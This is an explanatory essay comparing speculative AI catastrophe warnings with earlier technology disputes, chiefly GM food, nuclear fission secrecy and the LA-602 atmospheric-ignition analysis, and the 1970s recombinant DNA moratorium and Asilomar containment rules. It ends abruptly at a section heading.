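# AI risk and earlier technology debates: what genetically modified food, recombinant DNA and other cases show

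## What is being compared, and how to judge a comparison

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) drew warnings of grave harm before anyone had seen the harm happen, as nuclear physics, gene splicing, genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and particle colliders did before it. People who warn about AI and people who dismiss the warnings both cite these earlier disputes.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The risk is speculative, meaning that people argue for it from theory or analogy because nobody has yet observed the harm. A group of governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the report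 describes loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or even impossible. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously.

Nobody has a count of AI catastrophes from which to estimate risk, the way insurers use past crashes to price car policies. People instead compare AI with the past cases that seem closest, and they choose different ones. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens AI warnings to the failed forecasts of Paul Ehrlich, who predicted disaster from population growth. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest uses tobacco in *We've been here before!* (2026), arguing that AI companies mislead the public as earlier companies did. Microsoft also consulted experts on genome editing and other fields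 about how to test a new technology, for Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*.

### Two uses of genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants whose genes scientists have altered with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The abstract of Grotto (2019), *Genetically Modified Organisms*, describes GM technology in terms that could also describe AI: it is long-awaited and largely American, most scientists consider it safe, and some commentators fear it could cause planet-wide catastrophe.

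In one account, the scare over GM food deprived society of real benefits. *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, blames the general collapse of agricultural biotechnology in Europe on rules there against hazards that nobody had ever identified. The Genetic Literacy Project (2024), a website that defends GM crops, has applied the same lesson to AI by republishing an article which concludes that "the tech apocalypse never arrives." The article describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which alarm rises, then fades as people get used to a new tool, and the alarmists move on to the next one.

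The other account is about companies that dismissed their critics. When British shoppers resisted Monsanto's GM products in 1996, the company called them the "sad sacks of Europe", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto's public relations stumbles partly responsible for GMOs bad reputation* (2017). Hugh Grant, Monsanto's chief executive, later conceded to The Independent that the company's "hubris" had contributed to the backlash (reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto chief*). A writer in Undark (2019) had attributed "non-GMO" labels to pseudoscience but came to think their popularity reflected a well-earned distrust of the companies.

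These accounts can both be correct. GM food could be perfectly safe to eat and Monsanto could still have treated its doubters badly.

### Whether a warning was true, reasonable and well handled

Much confusion about old warnings comes from mixing up three questions: whether the warning was true, whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and whether the response was good. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, separated them in her study of the 1975 meeting where biologists set safety rules for recombinant DNA. The answers can differ widely, as a vaccination campaign that began in 1976 shows.

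In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole American population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, so the warning was false. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner nevertheless judge the warning reasonable, because a major epidemic had followed every previous new flu strain and several accepted theories of flu cycles pointed to one in 1977.

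The response is harder to defend. One member of the government's advisory committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign of a pandemic emerged. The committee never properly discussed the idea. By one account, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected it during a break because they thought distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. Failing to discuss the proposal properly would have been a mistake even if the flu had returned. Officials halted the vaccination campaign after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal.

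The damage was smaller with saccharin. The United States required a warning label on the sweetener in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not operate in people. Regulators could not have known that when they acted. A false alarm here means a warning whose predicted harm did not occur, whether or not the person who raised it reasoned badly.

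### Grace's six questions

Grace was a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization concerned with AI risk. She wanted to know how closely a past case resembled preparations for AI, so she asked Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell what made work on AI safety look unpromising to him. She settled on six features, each of which makes a risk harder to prepare for.

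| Question | The hard end of the scale | How Grace saw AI in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| How novel is the risk? | Unlike any problem seen before | Very novel: scenarios included total unemployment and government by non-humans |
| How many credentialed scientists are worried? | Few | Experts disagreed in public, and AI researchers rarely led the effort |
| How complex is the prediction? | More complex than the basic physics of climate change | Speculative reasoning across several fields |
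| Is the remedy useful only against that risk? | Worthless if the danger is unreal | Mixed: basic research has other uses, specific containment methods may not |
| How much feedback is there? | One attempt, with no chance to learn from failure | Little, since some mistakes would cost too much to repeat |
| How early does action start? | Fifteen years or more before the expected event | Mostly that early |

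People can get feedback even on efforts to prevent a disaster that could happen only once. Grace's example is the collapse of the ocean current that keeps Europe warm. Nobody can practice on the collapse itself, but if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air determines the odds of collapse, people can measure carbon dioxide each year to see whether their efforts are working. She found no strong equivalent for recombinant DNA or for AI.

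The value of a partial remedy also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and new rules halve the rate. The rules remove half the problem if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would end civilization, they delay the catastrophe by about a month.

Some of the 2015 answers are out of date. It is no longer true that AI researchers rarely lead the effort, since Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent, now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Grace chose the six questions to find out whether efforts of this sort can succeed. A case could match AI on all six without being evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

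### What a run of false alarms shows

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has compared fears of AI to old fears about coffee, as algon33 recounts in *the doomers were right*. People who make such comparisons argue that many predicted disasters did not come, so this one will not come either.

This argument is weaker than it looks. If twenty independent warnings each have a 5 percent chance of being right, the chance that all twenty turn out to be false alarms is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Yet few people would board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent and asks for precautions has not made a failed prediction when nothing happens. Grace makes the same allowance for the biologists of 1975.

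A run of false alarms is still evidence about how often such warnings come true. If each warning had an even chance of being right, the chance of twenty misses in a row would be less than one in a million. If each had a 14 percent chance, it would be about 5 percent. Twenty straight misses therefore refute the claim that warnings of this kind usually come true, and they count against a success rate much above one in seven. But they barely distinguish between low rates: twenty misses are only 2.3 times as likely if the true rate is 1 percent as they are if it is 5 percent. If each warning had a 1-in-20 chance of being right, it would take 59 misses for the chance of an unbroken run to fall below 5 percent. The record provides no evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody would survive to record a correct warning.

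All of this assumes that the warnings are independent, and often they are not. On the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a patient who keeps raising his dose of an experimental drug. His doctor objects at 100, 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine each time, but 1,000 milligrams kills him. The doctor was repeating one warning about an unknown threshold, so counting it as three failures overstates the evidence against him. Alexander adds on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that an example proves almost nothing if someone went looking for it to support their side.

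A comparison also depends on what counts as a failed prediction. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from CSIS, another Washington think tank, lists catastrophes that supposedly never occurred, including the "energy crisis", although oil prices soared in the early 1970s. The essay also faults a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed 7 million. It is odd to count that forecast as a false alarm, since a deadly pandemic spread around the world the following year.

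Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that various authors had called overreactions. Only four were cases in which regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the suspected risk was absent: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. In about a third of the 88, the danger was real. In another third, where Hansen and Tickner placed GM organisms, the evidence was unsettled.

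The count depends heavily on the definition. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is not among the four, though large studies found no link, because no authority ever restricted the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raised a different objection to an earlier version of the count, which labeled some highly uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. His criticism is fair, and it means the true number of false alarms could be well above four. The count does show that many supposed false alarms were not false alarms. It cannot show how often warnings in general are right, because all 88 cases came from people who were looking for overreactions.

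### Vested interest

A vested interest is a stake in money, funding, reputation or freedom from regulation that gives someone a reason to prefer one answer about a risk. Companies have the most obvious vested interests, but campaign groups need donors, and a scientist may have staked a career on a theory. Hansen and Tickner wrote for an agency whose previous volume on the subject was entirely about warnings that authorities had ignored.

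Testimony is weaker evidence when the speaker has a stake in being believed. If a firm always calls its product safe when it is safe, and also does so nine times in ten when it is dangerous, its assurance multiplies the odds of safety by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. But the assurance is not evidence of danger either. A listener who learns of the firm's stake should set the assurance aside and look at the test results, because their soundness does not depend on who paid for them.

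Knowing that an assessor has a stake in a technology can also help a checker decide where to look. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, whom Hansen and Tickner cite, argues that such assessors typically underestimate the technology's risks, in part because they treat hazards they have failed to identify as having zero probability. The place to start is therefore with hazards the assessment left out.

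Discussing motives is a mistake when it replaces this checking. The CSIS essay declares the warnings about AI mistaken and then says the only question is why anyone makes them. Guest reasons in the opposite direction, inferring from other industries' past lies that this one is dishonest. Motives in AI are also hard to read. Branch (2026), in *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*, recalls that Silicon Valley executives spent years warning that AI might pose existential risks. A seller who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his interest, but he may also be advertising its power.

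### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Its weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website. Under this form, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one bad inference, which Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes as moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", but it doesn't settle how much precaution to take.

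The strong form of the precautionary principle, as in the Wingspread statement of 1998, moves the burden of proof from the public to the person proposing an activity, who has to show that it is safe. Applied strictly, this can forbid almost anything new, since nobody can prove that an activity will cause no harm.

Some opponents of GM crops drew that conclusion and supported it with arithmetic. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Avoiding GMOs based on precautionary principle is flawed logic* (2014) describes their argument in order to reject it. They argue that even a small yearly chance of disaster accumulates, so the only safe course is a ban. At one in a thousand a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. The calculation is right if the yearly risk never falls, but if experience reduces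 that risk fast enough, the total can stay small forever. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Fear of rogue organism, global catastrophe drives anti-GMO hysteria* (2015) accepts that the fear of ruin is rational, but replies that people live with such risks every day, with or without gene modification.

According to Ethics Unwrapped, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection. He calls the precautionary principle "incoherent" because it ignores the harm a restriction can do by blocking a technology's benefits. American regulators faced this problem in the 1970s with nitrites, which preserve cured meat. Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. No single substitute did everything they did, so a ban would have reduced the cancer risk but increased the risk of botulism. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture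 instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add compounds that block the carcinogens from forming. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable levels of these carcinogens.

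## Nuclear physicists and warnings about the bomb, 1933 to 1946

By the early 1930s physicists knew that the atomic nucleus held enormous energy, but most doubted that anyone could put it to use. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, expressed this doubt at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The Times reported him as saying that anyone who expects a source of power from the transformation of atoms "is talking moonshine", according to Today in Science History, a website that collects scientific quotations.

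Rutherford was responding to people who hoped for cheap power rather than to fears of a weapon. He was right about the experiments of the day, in which accelerators used far more energy than the nuclear reactions released. An editors' footnote in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes a stronger version of Rutherford's statement, from his 1939 biography. In it he says, wrongly, of controlling atomic energy on a commercially useful scale that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so." But according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he also feared that nuclear energy might be unleashed before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace.

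Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. While crossing a street soon afterward, he thought of a way around the problem. If a neutron could split a nucleus that then released two neutrons, those two could split two more nuclei, and a large enough mass of the element would sustain a chain reaction. Repeated doubling is so fast that after about 81 rounds, a single neutron becomes as many neutrons as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

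Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about a war fought with atomic bombs, and he saw the danger at once. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, disliked secrecy and suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for the money.

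They were right that Szilard's early schemes would not work. He first hoped to use beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists were using a wrong value for the mass of helium. He later tried indium, which failed too. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons, and he reinstated the patent.

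### Fermi's 10 percent

By then Szilard was in New York. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell his colleague Enrico Fermi that fission might make bombs possible and that physicists should keep the subject secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant, and he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it."

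The only recorded account of this exchange comes from Szilard, who described it on tape about twenty years later. A surviving letter supports his description of Fermi. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot about possibly withholding results. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission work and, as Weart notes, did not mention secrecy.

Writers on AI have retold this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book warning that AI could cause human extinction. It goes straight from Szilard's 1933 idea to Rabi's question, but the two were more than five years apart, and Fermi was responding to new evidence from uranium and to a request for secrecy.

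Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi's approach suits a scientist deciding what to assert in a paper, where a claim with a 10 percent chance of being true doesn't belong. It is a poor guide to deciding whether to publish a paper that a hostile government could read. Fermi did set up an experiment to test whether a chain reaction was possible. Its eventual success does not prove that his estimate of 10 percent was a bad one in January 1939.

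### The attempt to keep fission secret

Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 detected the neutrons with Walter Zinn at Columbia. Fermi's group also detected them. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought this was wrong but accepted that he was outvoted.

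The group proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to record who made each discovery and when, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

| Whom Szilard and his friends approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, Britain | Promised support, and the group expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate |
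| Niels Bohr, Denmark | Doubted that a bomb was feasible or that secrecy would work, but went along |
| Richard Roberts and Merle Tuve's group, Washington | Promised to withhold future papers |
| Maurice Goldhaber, Illinois | Pledged secrecy |
| Frédéric Joliot's group, Paris | Refused |

Joliot's group had already announced in *Nature* on 18 March that fission releases neutrons. Weart gives several reasons why they would not hold back further results. Joliot believed in open science. His group thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

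Fermi now thought there was no secret left to protect. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. The head of Columbia's physics department, George Pegram, decided to publish, partly because Rabi wrongly believed that the results had leaked to Illinois, where Szilard had sent them in confidence. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, attributes the effort's collapse largely to Joliot's refusal.

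On 22 April the French group published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that a week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a weapons project. Secrecy might have delayed the German project, but probably not for long. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission.

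Secrecy worked better from 1940. Fermi had measured how few neutrons graphite absorbs, which showed that graphite could help run a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but Pegram took Szilard's side. German physicists, relying on their own measurement, gave up on graphite. American and British scientists also kept quiet about plutonium and about how little of the rare isotope uranium-235 a bomb would need. Before these discoveries, physicists had pictured a bomb as tons of ordinary uranium, so these secrets were more useful than the first one, which they had failed to keep.

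Secrecy was also a hindrance. In 1940 the chairman of the American government's uranium committee wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi from a meeting because the subject was secret. The secrecy also failed to stop Soviet spies, whose success Ord calls dramatic.

The warning that a bomb was possible proved true, but the fear that Germany would build one first did not. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on lessons for AI, points out that Germany decided against a full bomb project in 1942, while the Americans went on believing they were in a race. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew.

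### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 Teller raised a different danger with a small group of physicists at Berkeley. The heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse, until the reaction consumed the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that ignition was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

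Emil Konopinski made more careful calculations at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, so their figures may differ from those available before it. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

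A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. In simplified form, the gain for each nitrogen nucleus is

gain per second = ½ × N × σ × v × Q

N is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, σ (the cross section) is the effective target area for fusion, v is the average speed at which nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy each reaction releases. The factor of ½ is needed because each reaction uses two nuclei.

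Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They set σ at 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters, in effect assuming that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. For Q they used 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy of the most dangerous reaction they thought plausible. With N at 4 × 10¹⁹ and a temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, each nucleus would gain about 1.3 million MeV per second.

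The main energy loss is radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past other charged particles. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked out how hot the electrons would get by finding the temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it.

They then divided losses by gains to get a "safety factor", with any value above 1 meaning that the reaction dies out. The factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell to 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which the three physicists called "disquieting". Even so, they wrote that losses always exceeded gains, in an abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

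No bomb of the time could have come near that temperature over a large enough region. The fast particles from fusion travel about 57 meters in air, so a smaller hot region would lose them before they could heat it. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of roughly a million kilograms of uranium, even if all the energy went into the air. The physicists thought at most 1 percent of the energy would go there. In a region that large, radiation would also pick up energy from the hot electrons on its way out, which raises the safety factor further.

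They still allowed for a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred meters might cause worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

Later work strengthened their conclusion. Measurements from the 1970s suggest that σ is less than half of what they assumed, which alone would at least double the safety factor. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

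### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number for this risk comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. As quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account in 1976, saying ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

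AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, thinks Compton probably did set the limit, since he lived for three more years and never disputed the article. His silence is weak evidence, and Bethe believed that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

LA-602 contains a ratio of losses to gains, and that kind of calculation cannot produce a probability of three in a million. If the theory and its inputs are right, ignition is impossible, as Bethe said, so a probability of ignition makes sense only as the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

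That chance was small but not zero, since the same people had made mistakes on related problems. In 1939 Fermi and Szilard believed that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, showed them they were wrong. In 1942 Bethe and his colleagues thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and later found that igniting it was very difficult. Exaggerating σ and Q protected the calculation against wrong inputs but not against a process nobody had thought of.

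The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of ignition, the limit Buck reported, would mean about 7,000 expected deaths. This is an average over two outcomes, since either nobody dies from ignition or everyone does. It leaves out future generations. AI Impacts notes that counting even a low estimate of 10¹³ future people would raise the figure to 30 million.

By Buck's account, Compton made the decision himself. AI Impacts concludes that a few scientists and officials probably assessed the risk and decided how to handle it. The public did not learn of it until years later. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar worry about an underwater bomb test. He mainly feared that people might turn against science in general if they later learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence.

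### What carries over to AI

In 2026 an OpenAI researcher compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, he wrote, thought they might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. But Bethe, who had done the first calculation, told Horgan that by then he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite. He said the possibility did not cross his mind at the test, where he worried only that the bomb might fail to go off.

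Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI. AI Impacts found in 2023 that AI researchers had no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, and that theories of intelligence lacked the strong foundation that nuclear physics has. The expert estimates it cited ranged from about 1 percent to near certainty. These estimates are judgments, and no equation connects them to repeatable measurements.

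LA-602 could make every doubtful assumption as dangerous as possible and still find that the reaction died out, because physicists knew how hot electrons lose energy. No known law sets a comparable limit for advanced AI, so anyone who makes the most dangerous assumption at every step will arrive at catastrophe. Worst-case reasoning therefore cannot rule out an AI catastrophe as it ruled out ignition of the atmosphere, though this doesn't show that one is likely. Physicists could later use a similar approach for particle colliders because they again had established theory and observations to work from.

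Without such a calculation, people have to decide how much risk to accept while disagreeing about how large the risk is. Few have named a limit for AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 percent if humanity would learn the answers to its greatest questions. That is more than 6,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton, who believed the alternative might be a Nazi victory.

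## Recombinant DNA: scientists who paused their own research, 1971 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them feared that the results could cause new diseases. They could not settle the question by calculation because, according to AI Impacts, they lacked the kind of theory that had let physicists rule out an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. They stopped some of their own experiments while they decided what precautions to take.

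The dispute began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned in 1971. Berg later wrote that he wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, to carry new genes into mammalian cells. The project would also have put SV40 DNA into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack objected because SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumor cells, and Berg was going to put it into a microbe that grows in people. Donald Fredrickson had first-hand knowledge of the later dispute because he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main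 American funder of medical research, in 1975.

Berg was annoyed and argued back, but he asked his colleagues what they thought. David Baltimore of MIT recalled that they thought the chance of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. That autumn Berg postponed putting the virus into bacteria. Mertz said that she did not want to be responsible for even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of something dangerous. Taken literally, that probability is far too small to justify stopping any experiment, but nobody had measured the actual risk.

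Some evidence was reassuring. Several million people had received polio vaccine that was contaminated with the virus SV40 in the 1950s. Experts who met in January 1973 to discuss tumor viruses saw no sign that this had changed cancer rates, though they could not be confident without a fuller study. Bacteria that lived in the gut and kept copying viral DNA would also expose people in a different way than the vaccine had.

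### The moratorium of 1974

Berg's method of joining DNA was slow and difficult. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme, EcoRI, that made it much easier. EcoRI cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves short "sticky" ends. These ends match each other whatever organism the DNA came from, so a toad gene will stick to a bacterial plasmid. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used EcoRI to combine two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

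Boyer described this work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings. Someone in the audience exclaimed that they could now combine any DNA. Before leaving, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and a smaller majority voted to publish the request. Other scientists soon asked for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the kind of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

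The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off some experiments until they understood the hazards better or had ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The signers included Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA. They asked scientists not to give bacteria genes for toxins, or for antibiotic resistance that such strains did not already have, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. For experiments with animal DNA, they asked only that scientists weigh the risks carefully.

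The moratorium had no legal force, but everyone observed it. The field was small, and Grace notes that the committee limited its list partly to make it acceptable to other scientists. The pause also had a planned end, because the letter called for an international conference early in 1975 to decide what to do next.

### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. The organizers were Berg, Baltimore, Maxine Singer of NIH, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England. They kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda.

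On the second day a working group proposed detailed restrictions on experiments with plasmids. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in the six months since he had helped to start it. Watson had also argued for caution at the 1973 meeting on tumor viruses. When a Yale scientist said there that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for controlling cancer, Watson answered that the dead might include people with no connection to the research.

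Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work carried absolutely no hazard. Hardly anyone could say yes, so his question helped establish that some precautions were reasonable, though not how strict they should be.

The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how courts might hold scientists and their institutions liable if someone was harmed, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Berg told Grace that some listeners "blanched" and that the session changed the outcome of the meeting. The organizers worked through the night on a draft statement.

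They had not wanted a vote the next morning, because they expected to lose. Brenner asked for one anyway, and the participants overwhelmingly supported the draft. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen refused to endorse a document whose final wording he had not seen. Lederberg had warned earlier in the week that the recommendations might become legislation.

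Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak. If he was right, the lopsided vote is weaker evidence of what the participants believed. But some dissenters wanted more caution. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, refused to sign his working group's report on animal viruses. He wrote a minority report instead, asking that such experiments wait for safer bacteria and plasmids. A day later the group amended its report to endorse both biological and physical barriers.

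### Containment

The organizers set out the agreed rules in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which the Academy approved in May. The rules matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment uses bacteria and DNA carriers (plasmids or viruses) that can hardly multiply outside it.

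| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, entry for staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | Existing strains allowed until safer ones were available |
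| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, low air pressure so that air flows inward | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making an organism that could severely harm people or the environment | Airlocks, changes of clothing, showers, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that can grow only in the laboratory |

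Given the containment then available, Berg and colleagues asked scientists not to do experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes, genes for toxins, or more than ten liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The ban on mouth pipetting, which means sucking liquid into a tube by mouth, addressed a real problem, since many newcomers to the field were biochemists with little training in handling microbes. Berg recalled that experienced microbiologists were appalled to see students pour gallons of live culture down the drain. Better habits also protected laboratory workers from natural diseases, so this part of the response would have been useful even if recombinant DNA was harmless.

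An NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. When the committee drafted permanent guidelines that summer, 48 biologists complained that it had weakened the safety standards, and it revised the draft. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. Scientists had to follow them to keep NIH funding. Companies didn't have to follow them but generally did. Berg thought companies feared pickets and closure if their neighbors learned they were ignoring the rules.

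The NIH guidelines labeled the four levels of physical containment P1 to P4, from ordinary good practice to maximum security. They also graded strains of *E. coli* from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which scientists had grown since the 1920s. An EK2 strain had to be weak enough that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was for an EK2 strain whose weakness tests on animals or people had also confirmed.

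The EK2 standard allowed only one in 100 million cells to survive, but a liter of dense culture can hold about 10¹² cells. If all of it went down the drain, a strain that just met the standard could leave 10¹² × 10⁻⁸, or 10,000, survivors. Biological containment could therefore supplement careful handling but not replace it.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, made the first bacterial strain that NIH accepted as EK2. He damaged genes that the bacteria needed to make essential substances, including a component of their cell walls. Scientists supplied these substances in the laboratory, but the bacteria were supposed to starve or burst if they reached a sewer.

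Strains of this kind later proved hardier than their makers had believed. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that when he and his colleagues broke open wild *E. coli* near disabled bacteria, the disabled bacteria survived on the contents. Wild *E. coli* have the genes to make the nutrients that the weakened strains can't, and both kinds tend to end up in the same places. If the new organisms had been dangerous, biological containment would have given less protection than the survival standard implied.

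### Experiments on the danger

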